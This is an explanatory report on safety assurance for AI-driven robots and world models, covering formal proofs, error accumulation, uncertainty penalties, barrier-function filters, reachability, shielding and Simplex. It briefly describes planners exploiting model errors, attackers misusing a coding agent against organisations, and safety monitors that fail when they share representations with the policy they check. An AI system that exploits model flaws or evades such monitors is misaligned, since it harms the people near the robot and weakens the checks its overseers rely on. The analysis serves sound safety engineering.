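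EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs that the code cannot crash took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data to a library. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could have tested them all. Earlier verification projects were much slower. The proof for the core of the operating system seL4, which has only about 8,700 lines of code, took experts years.

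Such proofs are possible because code has exact semantics. The specification of a RISC-V processor, the type used in the proofs, defines what each instruction does to the processor's memory, and manufacturers build chips to match it. But the proofs apply to a model of the computer. They assume that the program runs as a single thread, and OpenNET notes that they don't cover libraries loaded while the program runs or hardware that behaves abnormally. They also don't rule out other kinds of bugs.

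The floors, pallets and people around the warehouse robot don't follow a specification, so a theorem about the robot would need assumptions, for instance that the floor has at least a certain amount of friction, the scanner detects every object taller than 10 cm, and people walk no faster than 1.6 metres per second. The proof would show that the robot can't hit anyone if these assumptions hold. Only measurements can show whether they hold, and the friction assumption may stop being true when somebody mops the floor.

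Sun and colleagues' experiments show how much one such assumption can matter. In the default simulation, their network recognised 88.8% of the states from which the humanoid could not stop safely. When they increased the floor's friction, it recognised only 74.7%. The robot's feet no longer slipped slightly as it braked, so it tripped in ways missing from the training data. Changing the joint damping or motor settings made almost no difference. The network was a learned monitor, not a proof, but a proof that assumed the original friction would also have missed the new falls.

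According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), the quality of formal verification as evidence depends partly on how well the verified model matches the real system. With software, engineers can easily check this match by running the model and the program on the same inputs. In related work that OpenNET describes, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language with a proof that it followed Python's semantics. Its output matched the standard interpreter's for 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, and the exceptions were known edge cases. A robot maker can't send a robot down a real aisle 1.7 million times, and no two runs would start in exactly the same state.

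Software proofs are still useful in robotics. If engineers prove that the program reading the scanner's data cannot crash, they remove one reason the robot might fail to see a worker. But the proof doesn't affect whether the robot recognises the worker in the data.

### Cases where software is more dangerous

Systems without bodies can also do irreversible harm. A software agent can delete the only copy of a database, transfer money or publish confidential records. Stopping it halfway can also be unsafe, since it may have cancelled an old booking without yet making the new one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

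Misuse can also spread much faster through software than through robots, because an attacker would need at least 1,000 robots to cause harm in 1,000 places at once. Anthropic reported in 2025 that suspected Chinese state-sponsored attackers had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations worldwide, according to SC Media. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*). That scan was meant to help defenders, but an attacker with a similar model could run the same search.

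Physical machines also have limited force, speed and reach. A moving robot's kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed, so a 100 kg robot has 200 joules at 2 metres per second and 50 joules at 1 metre per second. Engineers can enforce the lower speed with a weaker motor or different gears, whatever the network outputs. They have no equally simple way to limit the damage a software agent can do, because that damage depends on the agent's permissions and on everything connected to the systems it can use.

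Robots lose part of this advantage when they share software or a network connection. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how attacks familiar from digital systems can cause physical harm. For example, small changes to a camera's input can make a car misread a stop sign. Researchers have paid less attention to such attacks than to collisions and falls. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety and fewer on cybersecurity.

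It is therefore harder to show that a robot will not cause an accident, but usually easier to limit how bad a single accident can be. Engineers can test and replay a software agent much more, but the damage it could do may have no clear limit. How much assurance either system needs depends on what it can change, how quickly, and whether anyone can stop or reverse the change. A vision-language-action model that only writes its motor commands to a file cannot injure anyone. If an engineer lets the chatbot's answer about aisle 7 start a forklift automatically, the chatbot needs the same assurance as the robot.

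## How does an error in a world model become a dangerous action?

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) draws on 163 works to trace how a wrong prediction leads to an unsafe decision. It divides the process into six stages and gives the example of a robot approaching an obstacle it cannot currently see. If the robot's latent state no longer includes the obstacle, the world model may predict a clear path. The planner may then choose that path, and the robot may have too little time to stop.

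### Six stages, from data to update

Suppose a warehouse robot's camera sees a pallet jack, a low hand-pulled truck, standing in an aisle. A few seconds later a large box blocks the view, and the robot has to turn around the box. An error could develop like this:

| Stage | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Data and observations | Few training recordings show an object that disappears behind another and is still there afterwards |
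| State and memory | The latent state drops the jack once the box blocks the view |
| Dynamics and imagination | The rollout shows an empty aisle behind the box |
| Evaluation and planning | The planner rates a tight, fast turn above a wide one |
| Action and control | The camera sees the jack again at 1.3 metres, but the brakes engage 0.3 seconds later |
| Feedback and update | The log stores the planner's command and not the braking that took place |

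A robot moving at 2 metres per second needs 1 metre to stop if it slows by 2 metres per second every second. It would have stopped in time if it had braked at once, but the delay adds 0.6 metres to the stopping distance, so it hits the jack.

The last stage matters even when nothing gets damaged. Suppose an emergency brake stops another robot just in time, and the log pairs the command "drive on" with the result "standing undamaged in front of the jack". A world model trained on this record may learn that driving on is harmless. Wang and colleagues point out that a model of the robot's physics must be trained on the action the robot actually carried out. The proposed action, here "drive on", is the right entry only if the model is meant to predict the robot and its emergency brake together.

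Investigators assign a failure to the earliest stage at which safety-relevant information went wrong. If the recordings lacked such scenes, the jack accident began with the data, and engineers should collect more. If the recordings were adequate but the network still lost information about the jack, the accident began with state and memory, and collecting more of the same data may not help. The collision alone doesn't reveal which stage failed first, so investigators also need the stored observations, latent states, rejected plans, commands and actual movements. Most studies provide evidence about only some of these stages.

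Many prediction errors don't change the action. If the rollout gives the box the wrong colour, the planner still chooses the same turn. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant decision, such as which plan ranks as safest. This distinction fits the finding by Maes and colleagues that successful and failed attempts had similar prediction errors. Attackers can also cause errors by tampering with training data, sensors or planning, as Li and colleagues describe in their survey of embodied AI.

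### How small errors accumulate

Early errors in a rollout affect every later prediction. Suppose a model misplaces the robot by another 1 cm at every step, and any existing error grows by 10% per step. If eₙ is the error after n steps, then

eₙ₊₁ = 1.1 eₙ + 1 cm

If a world model adds 1 cm of error at each step and existing error grows by 10% per step, the total error is about 6 cm after 5 steps, 57 cm after 20 and 11.6 metres after 50. If existing error did not grow, the total would be only 50 cm after 50 steps. If it shrank by 10% per step, the total would never exceed 10 cm. Errors therefore accumulate most where small differences grow by themselves, as when a stack of boxes starts to topple.

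Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, derive results that lead to the standard bound on how far a model can misjudge a policy's total reward:

|predicted total − true total| ≤ γ ε r_max / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest error in the model's probabilities for the next state, summed over all possible next states, and r_max is the largest reward for one step. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less, so only about 1/(1 − γ) steps matter much. The term 1/(1 − γ) appears squared because the predicted state can drift further at every step, and all the drift so far affects each step's reward.

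Suppose ε is 0.01 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, about 10 steps matter, and the error is at most 0.9 out of a possible total of 10. With γ = 0.99, about 100 steps matter, and the error is at most 99 out of a possible 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. These bounds are worst cases, and real errors are often much smaller.

The usual remedy is to plan only a short way ahead and replan often, as in model predictive control. In the example above, the error is 6 cm for a planner that looks 5 steps ahead and 57 cm for one that looks 20 steps ahead. It is less clear how many accidents this prevents. According to Wang and colleagues, performance results in studies of rollout length do not directly measure distant hazards.

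A short planning horizon can also hide a hazard until the robot is too close to stop. A plan of five 0.2-second steps covers one second. At 2 metres per second, the plan covers 2 metres and the robot needs 1.6 metres to stop. At 3 metres per second, the plan covers 3 metres, but the robot needs 3.15. Replanning does not help with the pallet jack, because every new plan starts from a state that lacks the jack until the camera detects it again.

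### Why planners choose overrated actions

A planner picks the action with the best predicted outcome. That action may really be the best, or the model may have overrated it. Suppose the robot has four ways to deal with the box, and the model's predictions contain random errors:

| Plan | True value | Error | Predicted value | Uncertainty | Predicted value minus uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
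| Wide turn | 8 | −1 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Another aisle | 7 | −2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Tight turn | 3 | +5 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Wait | 5 | −2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The errors average zero, so a test of the model on all four plans would find no bias. But the planner chooses the tight turn, which has a predicted value of 8 and a true value of 3.

Comparing more plans makes the problem worse. Suppose every plan is worth 5, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best of 5 predictions will be about 6.2, the best of 100 about 7.5 and the best of 1,000 about 8.2, but the robot will still get 5. Training a policy on the model's rollouts can have the same effect, because it makes the actions that the model overestimates more likely.

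Yu and colleagues' method, MOPO, makes uncertain predictions less attractive. It learns from a fixed set of recordings and trains an ensemble, a group of networks that each predict the next state and how much it could vary. It then replaces the reward r with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

where u is the largest standard deviation that any of the networks predicts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The last column of the table applies this idea with λ = 1, and the wide turn now wins. Yu and colleagues proved that, if u is never smaller than the true error in the dynamics and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised total is never higher than the total it would really earn. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, reports that such penalties are common when a model learns from fixed recordings, and that u is typically the disagreement between the networks.

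One test used recordings of a simulated four-legged robot running straight ahead, but rewarded running at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO scored 2,531, compared with 2,312 for the best recorded run. MBPO, the method MOPO builds on, has no penalty and scored 14. MOPO also did better than MBPO on 11 of 12 standard datasets. The exception was a one-legged hopping robot with partly expert recordings, where MOPO scored 24, MBPO 56 and copying the recordings 112, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. So the penalty usually helps a lot, but it does not always make up for a poor model. These scores measure performance in simulation, not accidents.

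The most serious weakness of an ensemble is that all its networks can be wrong together, because they learn from the same recordings. If no recording shows an obstacle behind a box, all of them may confidently predict an empty aisle. Because they agree, the penalty is close to zero, and the tight turn again scores best. Adding more networks trained on the same recordings would probably not help.

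Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of u has no theoretical guarantee. Wang and colleagues cite a later method, COMBO, whose developers found cases where unreliable uncertainty estimates made performance worse. They also note that estimates can be right on average but wrong for the plans a planner selects. A planner that subtracts uncertainty will favour plans whose uncertainty the ensemble underestimates, for the same reason it favours plans whose reward the model overestimates.

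### When the state leaves out what safety needs

A latent state can contain everything the task requires and still omit a hazard. A value-equivalent model such as MuZero is not trained to represent a person who does not affect the reward. Models trained in other ways can also omit hazards. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes every practical world model as a lossy compression, which has to discard some detail.

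Constrained planning deals with hazards that the reward leaves out. Designers define a separate cost, for example 1 for every second that the robot spends within half a metre of a person. The planner then looks for the highest expected reward J_r among plans whose expected cost J_c stays within a budget d:

maximise J_r, subject to J_c ≤ d

*SafeDreamer* (2023) builds this into the Dreamer design. One network estimates future reward and another future cost, both from rollouts in the latent state. A multiplier sets how heavily costs count against rewards when the policy learns. In this kind of method, the multiplier rises while the cost is over budget and falls when it is under. Wang and colleagues count SafeDreamer as direct evidence that rollouts can support learning that accounts for safety costs, at least under the benchmark's assumptions. They add that its claims depend on accurate latent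 states and on how well the costs match real hazards.

A limit on average cost can permit rare disasters. A plan with a cost of 1 on every trip has the same average as a plan with a cost of 100 on one trip in 100 and zero on the rest. A planner can also exploit errors in the predicted cost by choosing a plan that seems to stay within the limit only because the model underestimates its cost. If the latent state no longer represents the person, the predicted cost of passing close to them is zero.

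*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tests directly whether a latent state has lost information about a hazard. In its simulation, a planner steers a ball through a maze that contains a randomly placed block. The encoder receives the ball's position and speed, along with camera images that show the block. The test uses 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in where the block is, so that the same action is safe in one and leads to a collision in the other.

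A classifier that used the planner's latent state could not tell the two scenes apart in any of the 600 pairs. The encoder had learned mainly by predicting the next latent state, and it kept almost no information about the block. An ensemble of predictors on top of this encoder would not have helped, because each would have received nearly the same input for both scenes.

Mootz and colleagues then added safety labels to the world model's training, but the classifier still separated only 10% of the pairs. With a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels, it separated 86%. When they used this encoder to check the planner's actions, the share of episodes ending in a collision with the block fell from 11% to 1%, and the ball reached its goal as often as before. This is a strong argument against relying on the planner's own latent state, though the results come from one maze and one world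 model.

Sometimes a robot's sensors don't capture the information it needs to avoid danger. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a real robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax got hotter than 72°C. The arm did so in all 20 trials when its world model used colour and infrared images, but failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials when the model used colour images alone.

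The researchers then trained a third model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. With this model, the arm lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The model still could not judge the temperature well, so the arm tended to lift the pan earlier than necessary and at less consistent temperatures. The extra training had apparently taught the model that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but not exactly when to lift it.

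In another task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The colour-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake only once. Kim and colleagues compensated by making the robot refuse to pour when the predicted probability of a spill exceeded a limit, which they set at 2% for the colour-only model and 24% for the model with the touch sensor. With either model, the robot then spilled rice in 14% of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, it poured in only 18% of trials using the colour-only model, compared with 60% using the model with the touch sensor. Caution can reduce the danger from missing information, but it also makes the robot refuse many safe actions.

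### Physical errors in generated video

Video world models often make visible errors, whereas errors in a latent state are hard to see. In *Non-penetrating World Models*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user keeps steering towards a wall or another obstacle. Across six models, the scene broke the laws of physics in an average of 74% of tests, usually because the viewer passed through the obstacle. The models' internal activations contained enough information to predict these failures, much as Balogh and Jelasity had found with illegal moves in chess models. Dai and colleagues used this information to detect and stop the movement, which reduced the failure rate to 16%.

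Generated videos of robots are especially prone to errors involving contact. *WorldPhy* (2026) lists examples such as an object that rises while the gripper closes on empty space, or one that keeps following the gripper after being released. *RoboProbe* (2026) tests for these errors by tracking the object and the gripper to find movement without a plausible earlier contact. It also checks for objects that appear or vanish, and for rigid parts of the robot that bend. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) provides artificial scenes for teaching video models that objects still exist when out of view and cannot pass through each other.

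A planner is especially likely to exploit a model that predicts success for actions that would fail. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 versions of robot and video models for this error. It changed successful actions so that they should fail, for example by weakening the grip or releasing the object too early. The models often showed the robot succeeding anyway. The 14-billion-parameter DreamDojo-GR1 showed a failure in only 12.8% of these cases. Wan 2.1 scored best, at 87.2%, but it completed only 58% of tasks when given correct instructions.

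The training data probably explain much of this, because robot recordings mostly show successes. After the smaller DreamDojo model, with 2 billion parameters, was trained further on recordings of one humanoid robot, its rate of completing ordinary tasks rose from 14% to 92%, but the share of failures it predicted correctly fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. A developer who looked only at ordinary tasks would have missed this decline. Larger models did not reliably do better. Yang and colleagues suggest including failures in the training data.

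The researchers also scored how well each model kept an object unchanged while something else covered it, an ability the robot needs for the pallet jack. The six models that take motor commands scored between 51 and 79 out of 100. The commercial video model Kling 3.0 Omni scored 100, but it takes written instructions, so a planner could not use it to compare two precise movements.

### Does better-looking video make a world model more useful?

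*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 measures of video quality into one score and compared 14 world models. The score's correlation with human ratings was 0.825, but its correlation with success at planning robot actions was only 0.36. Only six models were tested on planning, so the true correlation there could plausibly be anywhere from negative to very strong.

Other studies suggest that a generated video's appearance is a poor guide to whether a robot can succeed by following it. In *Dream.exe* (2026), four people rated how physically plausible generated videos of robot tasks looked. Their ratings had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how often a robot succeeded when it carried out the movements in the videos. The video model Veo 3.1 was best at showing the requested task, but the robot following its videos succeeded in only 3.3% of the tasks at the benchmark's first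 level. With SeedDance 2.0, which produced visually weaker videos, it succeeded in 15.1%. *World-in-World* (2025) found that precise control over what a model generates mattered more for task success than visual quality.

A model can do well at both video generation and control. *Motubrain* (2026) describes a world-action model that had the highest video score on WorldArena and succeeded in 95.8% of attempts across 50 simulated tasks. But its developers trained it to produce actions as well as video, so its success doesn't show that improving a model's video would improve its control.

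The planners in Shang and colleagues' own tests did much worse. The researchers paired each of the six world models with a network that turned its predictions into motor commands, and ran the commands in a simulator. The planners succeeded in 1–20% of attempts to adjust a bottle and 19–35% of attempts to press a bell, compared with 77% and 66%, respectively, for the vision-language-action model π0.5.

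Shang and colleagues also used two world models, CtrlWorld and Cosmos-Predict 2.5, to estimate how often five versions of π0.5 would succeed. CtrlWorld's estimates correlated strongly with the simulator's results, but both models consistently overestimated the success rates. The researchers suspect that the models had partly overfitted to successful recordings. An engineer who relied on these estimates would underestimate how often the policies fail.

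## What can be enforced or proved about a robot while it runs?

A bad plan causes an accident only if nothing between the planner and the motors stops it, so robot makers build control systems in layers. The bottom layer consists of limits built into the hardware. The next is a runtime safety filter, a separate component that checks each proposed action and changes or blocks unsafe ones. The learned policy sits above the filter, and a reasoning model at the top judges what an instruction means and whether it is sensible. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier.

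Engineers can prove the most about the lower layers, which deal with quantities such as force and distance. But some actions, such as handing a knife to a toddler, are dangerous for reasons those quantities don't fully capture.

### Limits in the hardware

If a gripper's motor can produce at most 20 newtons, about the force needed to hold up 2 kg, no command can make the gripper squeeze harder. This guarantee requires very few assumptions because it doesn't depend on a camera or a network. Google DeepMind (2025) lists limits on contact force among the classic safety measures in robotics, along with avoiding collisions and keeping mobile robots stable.

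This limit means the gripper can't lift a full cooking pot. The limit also stays the same whatever the robot is holding. A push of 20 newtons from a padded finger is harmless, but the same push with the tip of a knife can cause a serious wound.

### A safety filter, worked through

A filter for a mobile robot can start from the stopping distance:

D = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes engage, and a is how quickly the robot slows down. At 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², the robot travels 0.4 metres before the brakes engage and 0.5 metres while braking, a total of 0.9 metres. With a delay of 1 second, the total is 2.5 metres, and better brakes could shorten that by at most 0.5 metres.

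A rule that sets a fixed distance can therefore fail to prevent a collision. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) describes a robot that halts when a person is within 0.5 metres, a rule it calls trivial for a simple monitor to enforce. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, that rule is enough only if the robot is moving slower than about 1.35 metres per second. At 2 metres per second, the robot would hit the person even if the monitor worked perfectly.

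A control barrier function takes the speed into account. It is a number h that is zero or positive as long as the robot can still avoid an accident. Here it is the distance d to the person minus the stopping distance:

h = d − v·t − v²/(2a)

The filter permits only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, it has to fall more and more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. If h starts at zero or above, it can therefore never become negative.

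To use this condition, the engineers write it in terms of something the robot controls. Suppose the person is standing still and the robot is driving straight towards them with acceleration u. Then d shrinks at rate v, and the condition becomes

u ≤ (αh − v) / (t + v/a)

With α = 1 and the shorter delay, the filter does the following when the robot is moving at 2 metres per second and the policy wants to speed up by 1 m/s²:

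| Distance to person | h | Highest permitted acceleration | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 m | 3.1 m | +1.6 m/s² | Speeds up by 1 m/s², as proposed |
| 2.9 m | 2.0 m | 0 | Keeps its speed |
| 2.0 m | 1.1 m | −1.3 m/s² | Brakes gently |
| 0.9 m | 0 | −2.9 m/s² | Brakes firmly |

The filter never requires more braking than the robot can deliver. Even at h = 0 it requires 2.9 m/s², and the brakes can provide 4 m/s². Engineers have to check this for any barrier function, because the safety guarantee fails if the robot can't do what the filter requires. With α = 3, the robot could keep its speed until it was 1.6 metres away, but would then have to brake harder.

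In general, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step. It looks for the action u closest to the policy's proposal:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

For example, suppose a slow robot is approaching a wall and the filter can set its velocity directly. The filter limits its forward speed to 0.6 metres per second, and the policy outputs 1.5 forwards and 0.5 sideways. The closest permitted action is 0.6 forwards and 0.5 sideways, so the filter leaves the sideways speed unchanged. For an arm, u has one number per joint, and a computer can find the closest permitted action many times a second.

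The example leaves out two complications. First, the equation for u treats each command as taking effect immediately and uses the delay only as extra distance, whereas a strict proof would include the delay in the equations of motion. Second, people move. If somebody walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second during the 0.7 seconds it needs to stop, they cover another 1.1 metres, so the filter has to keep about 2 metres free. The filter can't stop them from walking into the robot once the robot is standing still.

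### Reachability analysis

Stopping distance makes a good barrier function when braking is the only way to avoid a collision. A robot that can also step aside or turn may still be safe at a shorter distance. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis computes which states are safe when the robot can use any action available to it.

Let l(s) be the safety margin in state s, for example the distance to the nearest person, with a negative number for a collision. The value V(s) is the smallest margin that will occur from then on if the robot acts as well as possible:

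V(s) = min( l(s), maxₐ V(s′) )

Here s′ is the state that follows action a. A program sets V equal to l everywhere, then repeats this calculation for all states until the values stop changing. Wherever V is negative, the robot is no longer guaranteed to avoid a collision. A filter can let the policy control the robot while V is well above zero, then switch to the best available action when V gets close to zero. To allow for gusts of wind or a person's movements, engineers use the worst s′ that these could cause.

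This guarantees safety from every state with a positive value, provided that the equations of motion are right and the disturbances stay within the assumed limits. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each variable can take 100 values, the program has to calculate V for 10,000 states with two variables and a trillion with six, which is roughly where exact calculation becomes impractical. A humanoid with 20 joints has at least 40 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. That gives at least 100⁴⁰ states, about the number of atoms in the observable universe. A neural network can approximate V for larger systems, but an error in the approximation can make a dangerous state look safe.

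Engineers can avoid most of this problem by analysing only how the robot's body moves across the floor. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026), language and vision models proposed movements for a four-legged Go2 robot and a small SVEA vehicle, and every velocity command had to pass a reachability check before reaching either robot. One test had a person moving through the workspace. The robots also had speed limits, fixed boundaries and an emergency stop. The paper cautions that these measures are not formal safety certification or a guarantee outside the tested conditions.

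### Shielding

Some safety rules concern sequences of events, such as "never enter an aisle until its barrier has opened". Shielding enforces such rules with a finite model that lists every state, action and way the environment can respond. A program searches this model for the states from which the robot can obey the rules forever. While the robot runs, the shield blocks any action that could take it outside these states.

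Suppose a robot moves along a row of cells at a speed of 0, 1 or 2 cells per step and can change its speed by at most 1 per step. It is moving at speed 1, with two free cells between it and a shelf. Speeding up to 2 would take it to the last free cell without a collision. But it could then slow down only to 1, so it would hit the shelf on the next step. The shield therefore stops it from speeding up.

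The guarantee holds for every sequence of actions in the model, whatever the policy has learned, but not for events the model leaves out, such as a second person entering the aisle. Adding that person can multiply the number of states by the number of places they might stand. When Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shielding for reinforcement learning in 2018, their examples included grid worlds and the video game *Pac-Man*, which are far smaller than a model of a real kitchen would be.

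Wang and colleagues use shielding as their example of a defence at the stage where a plan becomes an action. Related methods for robots that follow language models are looser. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists Safety Chip, which checks proposed actions against rules about order and timing, blocks violations and asks the language model for another action. It also lists *RoboSafe* (2025), which generates its safety checks as executable code. This code runs the same way every time, so if a model wrote a check incorrectly, the robot will repeat the error consistently. *RoboSafe* tested its method on three kinds of agent in a simulated household.

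### The Simplex arrangement

The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed Simplex so that engineers could use a complex controller without proving that it was correct. A simple controller that the engineers can verify runs beside it. A decision module monitors both and switches control to the simple controller before the robot reaches a state where that controller could no longer keep it safe.

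For the warehouse robot, the simple controller might just apply the brakes. Suppose the decision module checks the distance every 0.1 seconds and the robot cannot exceed 2 metres per second. The robot could travel 0.2 metres between checks, so the module has to switch to the simple controller at 1.1 metres rather than 0.9. Simplex replaces the policy's action instead of adjusting it as a barrier-function filter does.

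The guarantee depends on the sensors, the decision module, the simple controller and the calculation of when to switch. A fault in the complex controller also must not be able to stop the other components from working, for example by using up all the memory on a shared computer. The policy itself can be any size. Sha's example of a large system was the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

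Simplex is harder to use with a humanoid because the simple controller would have to keep the robot balanced. Ding and colleagues pointed out that nobody has determined how often such software fails.

### Verifying the neural network itself

The methods above treat the policy as a black box. Neural-network verification instead tries to prove that the network's output has a specified property for every input in a given range.

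Suppose a one-neuron network sets the braking to max(0, 3v − 2d), where v is the speed and d the distance. Engineers want to know how hard it brakes at speeds from 1.9 to 2.1 and distances from 0.8 to 1.0. Braking is weakest at the lowest speed and longest distance, where it is 3 × 1.9 − 2 × 1.0 = 3.7 m/s². The engineers therefore know that the network will brake by at least 3.7 m/s² throughout this range, without testing every combination of speed and distance.

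Real networks have many such neurons, and each can be active or stuck at zero. With 300 neurons, that gives 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks of this size for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, using a method that can rule out many patterns at once. Later tools have handled image networks with millions of parameters, compared with almost 5 billion in π0.7, but they have usually proved only that small changes to a particular picture do not change the network's answer.

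Besides the size of the network, a second obstacle is specifying what it should do. The networks for ACAS Xu receive five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, so engineers can state exactly when the system should advise a turn. A robot's network receives camera images, and as with the kneeling worker in aisle 7, nobody can specify the set of all images that show a person. Verifiers can prove that changing each pixel slightly won't make the network miss a worker it has detected, but they can't prove that it will detect the next worker.

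Engineers have to combine a proof about the network's output with a model of the robot's movement to show that the outputs prevent a collision over time.

### When the camera or the model of motion is wrong

The filter in the example relies on the distance it receives. If the camera system misses a person 2 metres away and reports the next obstacle at 10 metres, the filter calculates h = 9.1 instead of 1.1 and lets the robot accelerate, because its condition is still satisfied.

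Engineers can allow for limited measurement errors by adding a margin. If a scanner's distance reading may be wrong by up to 0.3 metres, they can subtract 0.3 metres from h. Measurement-robust control barrier functions, which *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) cites among earlier work, extend this idea to learned perception. However, no reasonable margin covers a person whom the network doesn't detect at all.

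An error in the model of motion can be just as serious. Suppose the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 2 m/s² instead of 4. It now needs 1.4 metres to stop. If its controller is still set for 4 m/s² and it starts to brake 0.9 metres from the person, it will still be moving at 1.4 metres per second when it reaches them.

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, tested a filter that uses live perception. It builds a barrier function from sensor data while the robot is running and applies it to the whole arm and any object the arm is holding. To keep the calculation fast, the filter uses a fine map only around the areas that matter most for the task. On the simulated SafeLIBERO benchmark, the vision-language-action model π0.5 avoided collisions in 23.1% of attempts by itself and in 91.2% with the filter. It also completed more tasks with the filter.

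That is a very large improvement without retraining the policy. But the arm still hit something in about 9% of attempts. The barrier condition would rule out every collision if it always held, so the remaining collisions must come from a gap between the mathematics and the simulated robot, perhaps an inaccurate obstacle map or a moment when no available command satisfied the condition. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran the filter on a real Franka arm while people and objects moved around it.

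A filter for a robot arm must also distinguish the objects the robot has to touch from those it has to avoid. Earlier filters used a vision-language model to identify the obstacles. According to *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), this is too slow to repeat at every step, so those filters did it only once, at the start, and could not follow obstacles that moved. The paper found that a few attention heads, components inside the policy's network, reliably show which object the robot is about to approach. At every step, its filter uses these heads to identify that object and treats everything else in the scene as an obstacle.

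This is fast, but it makes the filter depend on the network it is supposed to check. If the policy mistakes a person's hand for the cup it should pick up, the attention heads will point to the hand, and the filter will treat the hand as the target. Wang and colleagues warn of such common-mode failures in systems whose parts share data and representations.

### Safety filters inside a world model

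An equation for whether a bag of sweets is about to spill is hard to write, so *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) performs the reachability calculation inside a world model learned from camera images. A classifier learns which latent states count as failures, such as spilled contents. The world model supplies s′ in the equation for V, and a network learns V and the action that best avoids failure. The robot needs no demonstrations of how to recover from a dangerous state, because the program finds the recovery in rollouts.

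*AnySafe* (2025) lets a user redefine failure while the robot is running by supplying an image of the situation to avoid. The filter learns to handle many such situations because training treats images from the world model's recordings as possible situations to avoid.

*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) also used this approach to keep a walking Unitree G1 humanoid 1 metre away from obstacles, and compared filters that used a camera, a laser scanner or both. The camera-based filter needed fine-tuning for the real robot. The calculation ran on a separate computer with an Nvidia RTX 4080 graphics processor, so a robot with this setup also needs a safe response to a lost connection.

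The world model makes these calculations possible for scenes far too complicated for a grid, but it weakens what they prove. Wang and colleagues point out that a physics simulator can come with explicit assumptions about when it is valid, while a learned simulator depends on assumptions about its data and how well it generalises. Reachability analysis in a latent space shows at most that the robot will stay safe if the world behaves as the model predicts.

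Mootz and colleagues' maze experiment is a warning here, because the planner's latent state no longer represented the block. Their separately trained encoder made collisions much rarer, but that rate was measured in one simulated maze and could differ in another.

### The reasoning layer

A filter based on distance would not stop a robot from carefully handing a knife to a toddler. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 is meant to catch such problems. It controls when the action model is called, so it can prevent an action by not calling that model.

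Google introduced a benchmark for this role, ASIMOV-Agentic, along with the model, and describes the tests in the Gemini Robotics 2 safety report. According to Parada, the benchmark measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. For example, if one bottle contains water and another contains bleach, the model should ask which one the user means. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, add that the reasoning model has to monitor the surroundings and enforce safety constraints while the action model works.

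Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 did better than its predecessor and other leading models on two other safety benchmarks, one for following physical constraints and one for noticing people nearby. They also found that ER 2 stopped a humanoid robot when a person was near and let it resume only once the area was clear.

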